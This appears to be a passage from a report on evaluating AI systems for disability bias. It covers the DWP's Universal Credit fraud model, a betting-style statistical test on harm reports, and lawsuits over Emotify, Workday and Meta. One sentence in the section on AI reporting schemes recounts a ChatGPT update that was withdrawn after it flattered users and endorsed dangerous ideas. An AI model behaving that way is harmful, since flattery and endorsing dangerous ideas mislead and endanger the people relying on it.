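DWP had already analysed disability in an internal assessment from February 2024, which found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model flagged and in what staff decided. DWP released it to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP had blacked out so much that readers could not tell whether the model wrongly flagged disabled people more or less often than others.

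The assessment gave a reason to expect a difference. Disabled people tend to receive higher payments, so fraudsters have a motive to claim a disability. That would suggest more flags on people who say they are disabled, but the July 2025 assessment found far fewer on those who reported an illness. The model, the definition or the pattern of fraud may have changed, or the expectation may have been wrong.

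The two assessments may have used the same question. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a press release from a civil liberties group that obtained internal DWP documents, describes reported illness as one of the characteristics "used as proxies" for protected ones, in this case disability. If DWP used reported illness as a proxy for disability in 2024, it was right to stop calling the result a measure of disability. But the change leaves the public version with no disability result.

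Big Brother Watch says the model is "riddled with algorithmic bias" and wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. The evidence for bias against ill claimants is weaker than that phrase suggests. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be in a group's favour, and the model flagged ill claimants less often. Big Brother Watch published its criticism about two weeks before the figures on flagging were published, so the secrecy it complained about made its claim harder to check.

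DWP replied that it had appropriate safeguards and that its staff make every decision after looking at all the available evidence, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*. Human review protects claimants from an automatic refusal, but it doesn't prevent unequal delays or show that staff treat ill claimants fairly.

DWP says it withholds details because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. Amnesty International objects that people cannot change a characteristic such as race or disability to cheat the system. This objection is less convincing for reported illness, because a fraudster can lie on the form. However, DWP has since published the direction and size of the difference for reported illness, so it is harder to see why it had to withhold the direction for disability.

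Outsiders have struggled to get even the redacted material. Currie and Spring examined 51 information requests about DWP's automated fraud checks and found that the department had fully answered only seven. It released the February 2024 assessment to one person after refusing similar requests from others.

### What changed in 2026

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about whether the model catches enough fraud to justify checking honest claimants. The 7,000 refusals saved less than £5 million over three years. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP, when asked, did not say whether this exceeded the cost of the model. A researcher at the Public Law Project told Trendall that the small saving raised doubts about whether the model was proportionate. DWP pointed out that the model was three times better than random checks at identifying fraud risk,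 and has argued elsewhere that its controls as a whole prevent much more fraud than the model catches directly.

DWP concluded that there was "minimal concern of discrimination" without measuring eight of the nine protected characteristics, so for disability its conclusion rests on the safeguards alone. Amnesty told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using the lack of data as an excuse. That criticism is fairer as a description of what DWP has done so far than as a claim that no test is possible. DWP could encourage more claimants to answer the equality questions or ask a random sample of them separately.

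DWP planned to give details of the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment". Its permanent secretary wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the assessment on 10 July 2026, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. Retraining can change both ratios for ill claimants, even if it is meant to reduce differences by age and nationality. The figures 0.37 and 0.55 therefore describe the model as it worked in 2024–25, and a version that catches more fraud could be better or worse for disabled people.

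The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens who settled in the UK before Brexit, closed a separate inquiry into nationality in August 2026 without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It took into account classified information from DWP showing that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, along with other safeguards. But as with Trewin's applicants, leaving out a characteristic does not make the results equal. In 2024–25 the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. An assurance that the model ignores illness would not guarantee equal results for ill claimants either.

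## Harm reports that reveal an over-represented group

DWP could compare groups because it held the outcome of every request. Outsiders rarely have such records, but they can collect reports from people who think a system has harmed them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for these reports, which flags a group when its share of reports exceeds its share of users by more than a chosen factor. The test suits an unrecorded attribute because only people who file a report have to state their group. Beyond the reports, the evaluator needs only the group's share of all users.

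### From extra reports to extra risk

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users but files 17.5% of the reports. Its members report 1.75 times as often as the average user, either because the system harms them more or because they are readier to report harm. The two explanations multiply:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting.

Relative risk is the share of the group that the system harms, divided by the share of all users it harms. Relative reporting is the number of reports per harmed person in the group, divided by the same figure for all users.

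The evaluator can calculate only the left side, so they have to assume a limit on relative reporting. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the limit is 1.25. A group that is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

For each group, the test compares two hypotheses, where β is the chosen factor:

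- null hypothesis: share of reports ≤ β × share of users
- alternative: share of reports > β × share of users

The test flags the group if it rejects the null hypothesis. To choose β, the evaluator decides what relative risk would be unacceptable and multiplies it by the assumed limit on relative reporting.

A second formula allows for mistaken reports and estimates how much of the group the system harmed:

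share of the group harmed ≥ (β − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*).

Here *t* is how often harmed members of the group report and *f* is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for all users. If β is 1.5, *t* is 2 and *f* is 1, the system harmed at least half the group. This minimum depends heavily on *t*, which nobody can calculate from the reports alone. When harm is rare, most users have nothing to report, so harmed people may report many times as often as the average user. If *t* is 11 instead of 2, the minimum falls from 50% to 5%.

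### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an evaluator will want to flag an over-represented group early. But an ordinary significance test assumes a single look at a sample of fixed size, so repeating it after every report adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing many groups adds more chances. With 115 groups and a 10% risk of a false alarm for each, an evaluator could get 11 or 12 false alarms even if no group were over-represented.

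Dai and colleagues avoid this problem with a test that works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports equals the limit, which is β times its share of users. Suppose the limit is 20%. With the largest stake the test allows, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If 20% of reports come from the group, the gains and losses balance on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.

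When the bets are fair, the probability that the money ever reaches $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the betting lasts. The evaluator therefore flags a group when its money reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted risk, which is $1,150 for 115 groups and a 10% risk. The risk of ever wrongly flagging any group is then at most 10%. Testing more groups raises the target, but this delays a correct flag only a little, because an over-represented group's money tends to grow exponentially. The evaluator can also rerun the test on the same reports with a larger β to see how severe the problem is.

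The researchers compared this betting test with two versions of the standard Z-test, which flags a group when its count of reports exceeds the limit by a wide enough margin. The approximate version is fast, but its guarantee against false alarms holds only for large numbers of reports. The exact version is slower but valid for any number of reports.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

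The first experiment used real reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. Dai and colleagues replayed the myocarditis reports from 2021 in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. They set β at 2, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

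| Test | Reports before flagging men aged 18–29 | Reports before flagging boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Exact Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |

The order of the two groups makes sense, since regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until 10 May. Even with β at 3, the betting test flagged the young men after only 80 reports. Published analyses identified them as the most affected group only later, so the test might have saved time. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for. In 2021, that knowledge would first have had to come from doctors' case studies.

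A high share of reports also doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the illness. If young men had more myocarditis than other people for reasons unrelated to the vaccine, the test could still flag them. Similarly, disabled applicants might report more trouble with a hiring test because their internet connections were worse.

### Refused mortgages

The second experiment is closer to an AI hiring test because it concerns decisions about people. It used 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest US mortgage lenders, and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The researchers counted an applicant as harmed if the lender rejected them even though their debts were low relative to their income. Nobody had filed reports about these decisions, so the researchers simulated reports in three ways. The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings.

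| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk of the first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk of the first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. In one of the 100 orderings behind the 16,425 figure, the test had flagged no group after 40,000 reports, so it makes sense to start with a low β. At the lowest setting, the exact Z-test needed 1,065 to 2,002 reports. The approximate Z-test needed 60 to 85, but the groups it flagged had suffered somewhat less harm.

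These results are better than the formula guarantees. When mostly people with poor finances reported, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harmed person as the average. With β at 1.2, the formula guarantees only that the group's relative risk is at least 1.2 ÷ 2.7, or 0.44, which could be less harm than average. The flagged groups did have a high risk in this dataset, but groups that report more than others won't always have suffered more harm.

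The measure of harm is also debatable. It counts refused applicants with healthy finances as a share of everyone in the group, so a group with a larger share of financially healthy applicants would score higher even if the lenders treated all financially healthy applicants alike.

### The disabled share of users

Suppose 25% of the reports about a hiring test come from disabled people, and the evaluator sets the threshold β at 1.75. If disabled people are 10% of applicants, they are over-represented 2.5 times, and the statistical test will flag them once it has enough reports. If they are 21% of applicants, the ratio is 1.19 and the statistical test should not flag them. The 10% and 21% figures both come from Rennane and Morris's panel. The first is based on the WG-SS alone, and the second also counts people who describe themselves as disabled.

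The reporting form therefore has to use the same question as the survey that supplies the user share. About 18% of that panel considered themselves disabled, compared with 10% counted by the WG-SS. If the form asks people whether they consider themselves disabled but the evaluator takes the user share from the WG-SS, the ratio for a perfectly fair system would be 18 ÷ 10, or 1.8. The test would eventually flag that system only because the two questions are different. National figures may also be wrong for a particular employer, whose applicants may be younger or healthier than adults in general.

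Detecting over-representation takes far more reports when the group is small. For example, an evaluator might test ten groups with a total false-alarm risk of 10%, when one group is over-represented 2.5 times. At the betting test's fastest possible growth, detecting that group would take roughly 260 reports if it makes up 10% of users, but about 3,200 if it makes up 1%, as screen-reader users might. Few employers will receive that many reports about one hiring test, though a vendor whose test many employers use might.

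### Who files a report

Differences in willingness to report can hide a real harm or make one appear where none exists. Suppose 10,000 people take a hiring test, 1,000 of them disabled. The system wrongly rejects 5% of the non-disabled applicants, or 450 people, and a fifth of those, or 90 people, file a report.

| Disabled applicants wrongly rejected | Share of them who report | Their reports | Share of all reports | Over-representation |
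|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 10% | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 100 (10%) | 20% | 20 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 100 (10%) | 40% | 40 | 31% | 3.1 |
| 50 (5%) | 40% | 20 | 18% | 1.8 |

In the first row, the system harms disabled applicants at twice the rate of others, but their reluctance to report hides the difference completely, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence of fairness. In the last row, the system treats both groups alike, yet the ratio is the same as in the second row, where disabled applicants really are harmed more. A flag is therefore evidence of unequal harm only if the evaluator has good reason to set a limit on how much more likely disabled applicants are than others to report harm.

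Disabled people may report harm less often. A rejected applicant may not know that an algorithm was involved, whereas someone with a vaccine side effect knows they had the vaccine, and doctors have to report some side effects. Trewin's five applicants might notice that the test was awkward to use with a screen reader, but not that the system had marked them down for slow answers. As with surveys, an inaccessible form or fear of disclosing their status may stop people from reporting, especially if the employer runs the scheme.

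Organised communities may report more. If a blind people's association sends the form to its members, reports from blind applicants could rise sharply without any change in the system. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, also worry that people may deliberately flood a scheme with reports, as happens with online reviews. They think researchers can learn how serious these problems are only by running a real scheme. Researchers could compare how often different groups report problems by asking a random sample of applicants whether they had a problem and whether they reported it, although the survey would miss some of the same people the reporting scheme misses.

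### Asking about the barrier

Most people can describe what went wrong more easily than they can show that a system discriminated against them. A useful form for a hiring test would ask:

- which test the person took, when, and at which step the problem arose
- what stopped or slowed them, such as a timer or a video without captions
- how they were using the test, for example with a screen reader or only a keyboard
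- what adjustment they needed, whether they asked for it and what happened
- optionally, whether they are disabled, in the same words as the survey that supplies the user share

Harvard University already invites reports of this kind about its websites and online tools, though not specifically about AI. Harvard's *No, It's Not Just You* (2026) gives examples such as a button that users can't reach with a keyboard and a form that doesn't work with a screen reader. According to Harvard's *Someone Found an Accessibility Issue. Now What?* (2026), staff try to reproduce the problem, look for a temporary workaround and, where appropriate, refer the person to someone who can arrange an adjustment.

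None of this requires a diagnosis, so the form can also reach people who don't have one or don't call themselves disabled. Reported problems can often be confirmed without statistics. If one person reports that they can't reach the "submit" button with a keyboard, anyone can check, and the employer should fix it even if no one else reports it.

Statistics are more useful for harms that a single case can't establish, such as an unusually high rejection rate. Dai and colleagues note that groups need not be demographic, so an evaluator could define one by how people use the system. If 2% of applicants use only a keyboard but file 12% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of six. The evaluator can't run this test on "people stopped by the timer", because everyone in that group has had the problem and there is no separate share of users to compare with their share of reports.

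Grouping people by how they use a system has drawbacks too. It can still reveal a disability, and employers may not know how many applicants use only a keyboard. Dai and colleagues advise using legally protected characteristics when the aim is to show unlawful discrimination, so a formal complaint may still require asking people whether they are disabled.

### Schemes that collect reports about AI

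Social media already works as an informal reporting scheme. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began complaining that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that the fault affected all kinds of users and was easy to turn into a popular post. A fault that affects only a few screen-reader users is much less likely to spread.

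Several organisations have set up forms for reporting harm from AI. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy group, invites accounts of harm from algorithms through its *HARM REPORT* and makes questions about the person optional. The Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch opened a public register, the *AI Harms Register*, in March 2026. AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, a form for a public collection of AI incidents, requires a real name and an email address, which could deter someone who is hiding a disability from an employer. All three accept reports about any AI system, so there is no single population of users to compare with the people who report.

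New York City lets people report employers that used an AI hiring tool without the required bias audit, according to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. But in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a city council committee that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. Employers may be obeying the law, or applicants may not realise that there is anything to report. The law requires employers to notify applicants about these tools, but applicants who are not notified may never learn that an employer used one.

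Someone also has to analyse the reports together. Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast VAERS, whose staff look for unusual patterns, with the US consumer finance regulator's complaint database, which mainly passes each complaint to the company concerned. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, so the data could support more than individual replies. As of June 2025, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that combined individual reports, analysis of the whole collection and a planned response.

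Under a standard from Accessibility Standards Canada (2025), a federal agency, organisations that use AI should keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions, barriers and unequal treatment of disabled people. They should let disabled people or their representatives complain anonymously, and publish details only with consent. If a national monitoring system is created, organisations would send their records to it, which could bring together enough reports to study small groups. To test those records for over-representation, an evaluator would still need an estimate of how many of each system's users are disabled.

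## Complaints about a single barrier: Emotify, Workday and Meta

Barrier review means checking whether a feature of a system would exclude people with a particular impairment who could do the task, without calculating a group rate. For example, if one applicant reports that a button doesn't work with a keyboard, an evaluator can confirm the fault without statistics. The evaluator has to understand the impairment and the task, but doesn't have to know which applicants are disabled. On one view, a fairness test for disability should consist entirely of checks like this.

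### What American law asks of a hiring test

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts tests that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities". An employer may use such a test only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A group rate can help show that a test excludes a class, but the law also covers tests that screen out a single individual.

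The person must be qualified, meaning able to do the essential parts of the job with or without a reasonable adjustment (an "accommodation" in American law). Employers must make reasonable adjustments for limitations they know about, unless this would cause them undue hardship.

Suppose a company selects 30% of its disabled applicants and 30% of its other applicants, but rejects a blind accountant whose screen reader couldn't open the spreadsheet in the hiring test. The accountant still has grounds for complaint despite the equal rates, because other disabled applicants' success didn't give the accountant a chance to compete. The company would have to explain why the job requires that file and why it couldn't have supplied the same figures in another format. Trewin's five applicants, who were marked down for slow answers, are in a similar position.

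In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues that the question in civil rights law has always been whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows is writing about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which doesn't cover disability, but the same question is central to a barrier review. An evaluator has to establish what the test measures, what the job needs, who would fail for reasons unrelated to the job, and what the employer could do instead.

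### Whether group rates count the wrong thing

Group rates also face a philosophical objection. Theories of distributive justice, which set out how a society should share benefits and burdens, each need a measure (what to share) and a rule (how to share it). A test for equal selection rates uses job interviews as its measure and equality as its rule. Lundgard (2020) argues in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* that fairness researchers have paid too little attention to whether they chose the right measure.

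The philosopher John Rawls measured justice by resources, including income, rights and opportunities. Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that this measure ignores differences between people and their circumstances. He proposed measuring capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do and be. For example, an employer that gives everyone 30 minutes for a test divides time equally. But if a screen reader takes 50 minutes to read the questions aloud, a blind applicant can't show what they know in 30 minutes. Lundgard thinks many fairness measures in machine learning resemble Rawls's measure and have the same bias against disabled people.

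This is a good argument for changing what evaluators measure, but not for dropping comparisons between groups. An evaluator could measure a capability by group, for example by comparing the shares of blind and sighted applicants who were able to finish the test. Measures of resources also have a practical advantage on one of the criteria Lundgard discusses, whether the public can understand and verify a measure, because it is easier to count interviews than to establish who had a real chance to show their ability.

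The disability researchers Cynthia Bennett and Os Keyes make a broader objection in *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2020). One of their examples is software that helps to diagnose autism, which might strengthen doctors' power to decide who counts as autistic even if it were equally accurate for every group. Similarly, a hiring test that rejected equal shares of autistic and non-autistic applicants could still be rejecting them for lacking a skill the job doesn't need.

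### Emotify and the skill of reading faces

On 6 October 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. Their complaint focuses on Emotify, a test that Criteria markets as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. According to the ACLU (2026), this task closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions, so Emotify may screen out qualified people with those conditions.

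The complaint is a request for an investigation, so these are allegations. The reasoning is that Emotify measures, at least in part, how well someone reads faces, which some autistic people find difficult and many jobs hardly require. The table gives three invented examples.

| Job | Need to read faces | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Very little | Find the errors in a set of accounts |
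| Telephone support worker | None, but must notice when a caller is upset | Handle a practice call |
| Nursery teacher | Probably considerable | Spend a supervised hour with children |

A bookkeeper who fails Emotify has failed for a reason unrelated to the job. The support worker's case is less obvious because the job requires some emotional skill. But callers convey emotion through their voice and words, and someone who struggles to read faces may be good at noticing both. The employer has a better argument for testing a nursery teacher's ability to read faces, but it would still have to show that Emotify predicts how well people work with children.

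The type of barrier also determines which adjustment would help. Trewin's five applicants mainly needed the system to disregard their speed, which was incidental to what the employer wanted to know. That would do little for someone who can't identify the emotion however long they look, who needs a different test or for the employer to ignore the score.

The ACLU also argues that Emotify is unlawful regardless of how autistic applicants score. Both the ADA and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act forbid employers to ask about disability or require a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. The ACLU argues that Emotify probably counts as one of these because it is likely to reveal a disability. If so, using it before an offer would be unlawful even if autistic applicants passed as often as everyone else. The rule that stops employers from recording which applicants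 are autistic, and so from calculating their pass rate, would also stop them from using a test that reveals who is autistic.

Similarity to a diagnostic test is weaker evidence that a hiring test is unfair. A spelling test resembles part of an assessment for dyslexia, but a publisher has good reason to give one to proofreaders. Criteria's customers could likewise argue that sales staff or nurses need to read faces. In its announcement, the ACLU says only that Emotify "may" screen out or disproportionately affect autistic people, and gives no scores. An evaluator could get better evidence by giving Emotify to people who already do the job well, some of them autistic. If good bookkeepers often failed, whether or not they were autistic, the test would be a poor way to choose bookkeepers.

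The ACLU used similar reasoning in 2024 against ADEPT-15, a personality test from the consultancy Aon. Applicants say how far they agree with statements such as "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face," which the trade publication HR Dive quotes. On this test, an autistic applicant can avoid the barrier by lying, so the test may penalise applicants for being honest as well as for being autistic.

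### A hundred rejections through Workday

A feature of Emotify is visible to anyone who takes the test. Critics of Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, have a harder task because they can see only the rejections.

Derek Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the allegations. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One of the jobs matched work Mobley was already doing for that employer as a contractor. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. Many of the employers required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. Mobley says people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests.

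The complaint about personality tests describes a barrier, but Mobley's legal claim depends on a group disparity. To claim disparate impact, plaintiffs must point to a significant disparity affecting a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between them. Judge Rita Lin applied this standard to disability as well as to race and age, and allowed the claim to proceed. At this stage, a court assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make the claim plausible. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination based on race and age because she found no adequate allegation that Workday intended to discriminate.

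The strength of a hundred rejections as evidence depends on how likely a qualified applicant was to pass each screen and whether the results were independent. If the chance of passing was 5% and the results were independent, the probability of 100 rejections would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With a 2% chance, it would be about 13%. The results probably weren't independent, since an ordinary weakness in a CV would count against the same person every time. Mobley is also Black and over 40, and one person's rejections can't show which characteristic, if any, caused them.

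Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, brought the disability claim that courts considered in 2026. In March the judge dismissed it because it contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities (HR Dive, 2026). The judge let Hughes revise the claim, and the new version alleged that the software uses information often associated with such conditions, including employment gaps, medical leave and patterns typical of treatment and recovery.

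On 22 June, the judge allowed this version to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) correctly describes the decision as a refusal to dismiss a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability, but the question before the court was narrower. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday had argued that Hughes wasn't entitled to add a new theory, and the judge decided that the additions fell within the permission already given. The judge did not find that Workday's software uses such proxies. The same order let claims under California law go ahead, but those concern race, sex and age. Hughes's disability claim is under the federal ADA.

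Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that its customers control their own hiring. Even if the technology looks only at job qualifications, it could still cause the harm Hughes describes, because a year of cancer treatment can reduce someone's work experience, which is a job qualification.

Screening software that favours an unbroken work history would reject some people with cancer or asthma without recognising their illness. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing doubted that screening software could detect these conditions, which is reasonable if software has to recognise an illness before it can discriminate. Bussing was writing about the March decision, before Hughes added the details about leave and treatment.

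These two possibilities call for different remedies. If a system infers illness from a gap, its developer should stop that. If it marks applicants down for any gap, the employer has to explain why continuous work matters for the job. The employer might have a good reason in the case of a surgeon who has not operated for three years, but probably not in the case of a receptionist who took six months off.

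### Activity scores and medical leave at Meta

The third dispute concerns people who already had jobs. Meta announced in May 2026 that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its staff, and 26 of them sued in July. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report that all 26 had taken protected leave and had asked for or received an adjustment for a disability. About half had taken leave for pregnancy, a new child or other family care.

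According to the complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), Meta used internal AI tools to "score, rank, and select employees". The tools allegedly drew on records of keystrokes and other activity, a dashboard showing how much each person used AI, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. The workers argue that someone on leave cannot build up such scores. Meta says the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

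The alleged fault is simple arithmetic. Imagine a ranking based on the number of tasks each employee finished in six months.

| | No leave | Three months' leave | No leave, but pain slows work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months worked | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Tasks finished per month worked | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total tasks | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The second employee works as fast as the first but has half the total. Dividing the total by the number of months worked removes the difference, but it doesn't help the third employee, whose disability reduces their output every month. The employer would have to consider whether an adjustment, such as different equipment, would raise that person's output, and whether the number of tasks is a good measure of their work.

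Keystrokes are an especially poor measure for some disabled people. Someone with arthritis who dictates reports may produce as much text as a colleague while pressing hardly any keys. An evaluator can identify this barrier without knowing how many Meta employees use dictation.

A manager who trusted an unadjusted total would rank the second employee near the bottom, just as a program would, so it matters little to this argument which of them made the final choice. Meta's statement would be a better answer if its managers didn't use the scores or corrected them for leave, but whether either is true is still unresolved.

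The workers also allege that Meta selected people on leave disproportionately. Testing that claim requires comparing selection rates for people who had and hadn't taken leave, which can't be calculated from 26 plaintiffs alone. If 5% of Meta's staff had taken such leave and the company had ignored it when selecting people, about 400 of the 8,000 selected would have taken leave. Meta has leave records, so it could calculate the actual number. The workers separately compare women with men, on the grounds that women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. This comparison is much easier to make than one by disability because employers usually record sex.

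The workers had already begun arbitration, as their contracts required, and asked the court to stop Meta from dismissing them in the meantime (*Wave of the Future*, 2026). According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, the court refused a temporary order because arbitration could remedy the harm. That decision did not settle whether Meta discriminated.

### Harms that no single case reveals

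Barrier review cannot show how common a harm is. An employer that learns of 40 faults in its hiring system will want to know which one excludes the most people, but complaint counts are a poor guide because some groups complain more than others.

Supporters can reply that the employer often doesn't need to know how many people a barrier affects. If adding captions to a video costs little, the employer should add them whether they help three applicants or 300. The legal duty to make reasonable adjustments likewise concerns the cost of the adjustment, not the number of people who need it. The reply is less convincing for expensive repairs, because money spent on one barrier can't be spent on another.

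Some harms also involve no fault that anyone could identify in a single case. Wang, Shen and Thaler found a 6% penalty for stating a disability. With that penalty, a system that selects 30% of other applicants would reject about 72 of every 100 disabled applicants, 70 of whom would have been rejected without it. None of the 72 can tell whether the penalty caused their rejection, and a reviewer could detect a penalty this small only by comparing many cases.

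### Waiting for someone to complain

Experts cited by Claims Journal think few people have sued over AI hiring tools partly because many applicants don't know that employers use them. Individual complaints have become more important in the United States because, as Ortutay and Olson explain, the Trump administration has told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, and the EEOC has dropped some of them. Workers can still sue on their own, but they need time, money and some idea of what went wrong.

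An evaluator can also look for barriers before anyone applies or complains, by checking the test for steps that depend on sight, hearing, speed, hand control or reading faces. The ACLU's case against Emotify largely takes this approach, because it starts from the content of the test.

In March 2025, the ACLU of Colorado filed a complaint about HireVue's video interview platform, which the software company Intuit used. HR Dive reports that a deaf Intuit employee seeking promotion had allegedly asked for captions written by a person so that she could follow the instructions and questions. An early review, done before a deaf candidate's promotion depended on the captions, could have played the questions and compared any automatic captions with the words spoken.

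Fixing a barrier in advance also helps people who would never ask for an adjustment. Employers have to adjust only for limitations they know about, so an applicant who needs more time must usually reveal something about a disability to get it. Removing an unnecessary timer helps that applicant, as well as people who fear disclosure or have no diagnosis.

In an early review, evaluators find only the barriers they think of. A sighted reviewer may confirm that a screen reader can read every question but not notice that it also reads the countdown aloud every second. Disabled testers would catch many such faults, but no small group will have every impairment, and people with several impairments may face barriers that none of the testers encounters.

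### Models with no visible rule

A timer is much easier to review than a model that combines hundreds of details into one score. Outsiders may not be able to get the evidence at all. In May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The data was confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. Workday could therefore tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the data from the people suing it. The court also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from them.

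The judge did order Workday to produce workforce reports it had prepared for the government. The main one, the EEO-1, breaks down a company's staff by race and sex but not by disability, so even a successful request for evidence can yield no disability data.

Courts can sometimes demand an explanation of individual decisions instead. Manatt reports that the court in the Meta case ordered the company to explain how and why it had selected four workers who depended on it for their visas. Such an explanation could reveal that a score did not account for leave. But managers could also put together a plausible story afterwards, so the court or the workers would need the underlying scores to check it.

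The ADA gives employers a reason to understand the models they use. Once a test screens out a disabled person, the employer has to justify the test as job-related, which is difficult if nobody can explain the low score. But the rejected person must first show that the model screened them out because of a disability, and they may need the same hidden information to do so.

An evaluator with access to the model can still look for barriers with paired tests, such as the same CV with and without a year's gap. This works well when a single feature creates the barrier, but a model may penalise a gap only when part-time work follows it. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so testing every combination on many CVs soon becomes impractical. Knowledge of disability can narrow the search. Someone who knows how people return to work after cancer treatment would test early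 for a gap followed by part-time work.

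## One hiring test examined by each method

The methods are easier to compare on a single test with a known effect. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a company and take an online test of how well they read emotions in faces. They choose an emotion for each photograph, and a model passes or fails them based on their answers. This test and its figures are invented, though the test resembles Emotify.

| | Autistic applicants | Other applicants | All |
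|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Passed | 120 | 5,820 | 5,940 |
| Pass rate | 40% | 60% | 59.4% |

The company doesn't know which applicants are autistic. Their pass rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the other applicants. If the rates had been equal, 60 more autistic applicants would have reached the next stage.

### What each method would find

An evaluator with access to medical claims might use a proxy that identifies 30% of autistic applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The proxy would flag 90 autistic people and 97 others. The pass rate would be 50.4% among the 187 people flagged and 59.6% among everyone else, so the gap would appear to be about 9 points. As with the Medicaid frailty rules, this figure depends on the proxy's errors being unrelated to passing. If the 90 autistic people flagged had passed 60% of the time, the evaluator would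 have seen almost no gap.

Because so few applicants are autistic, the apparent gap would shrink to less than 3 points if a proxy wrongly flagged 5% of non-autistic applicants instead of 1%.

Alternatively, the evaluator could recruit 100 autistic people and 100 others to take the test. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points, so the result would usually fall between 6 and 34 points. A panel of this size would detect the 20-point gap about four times in five. If the true gap were 10 points, it would miss it about 70% of the time.

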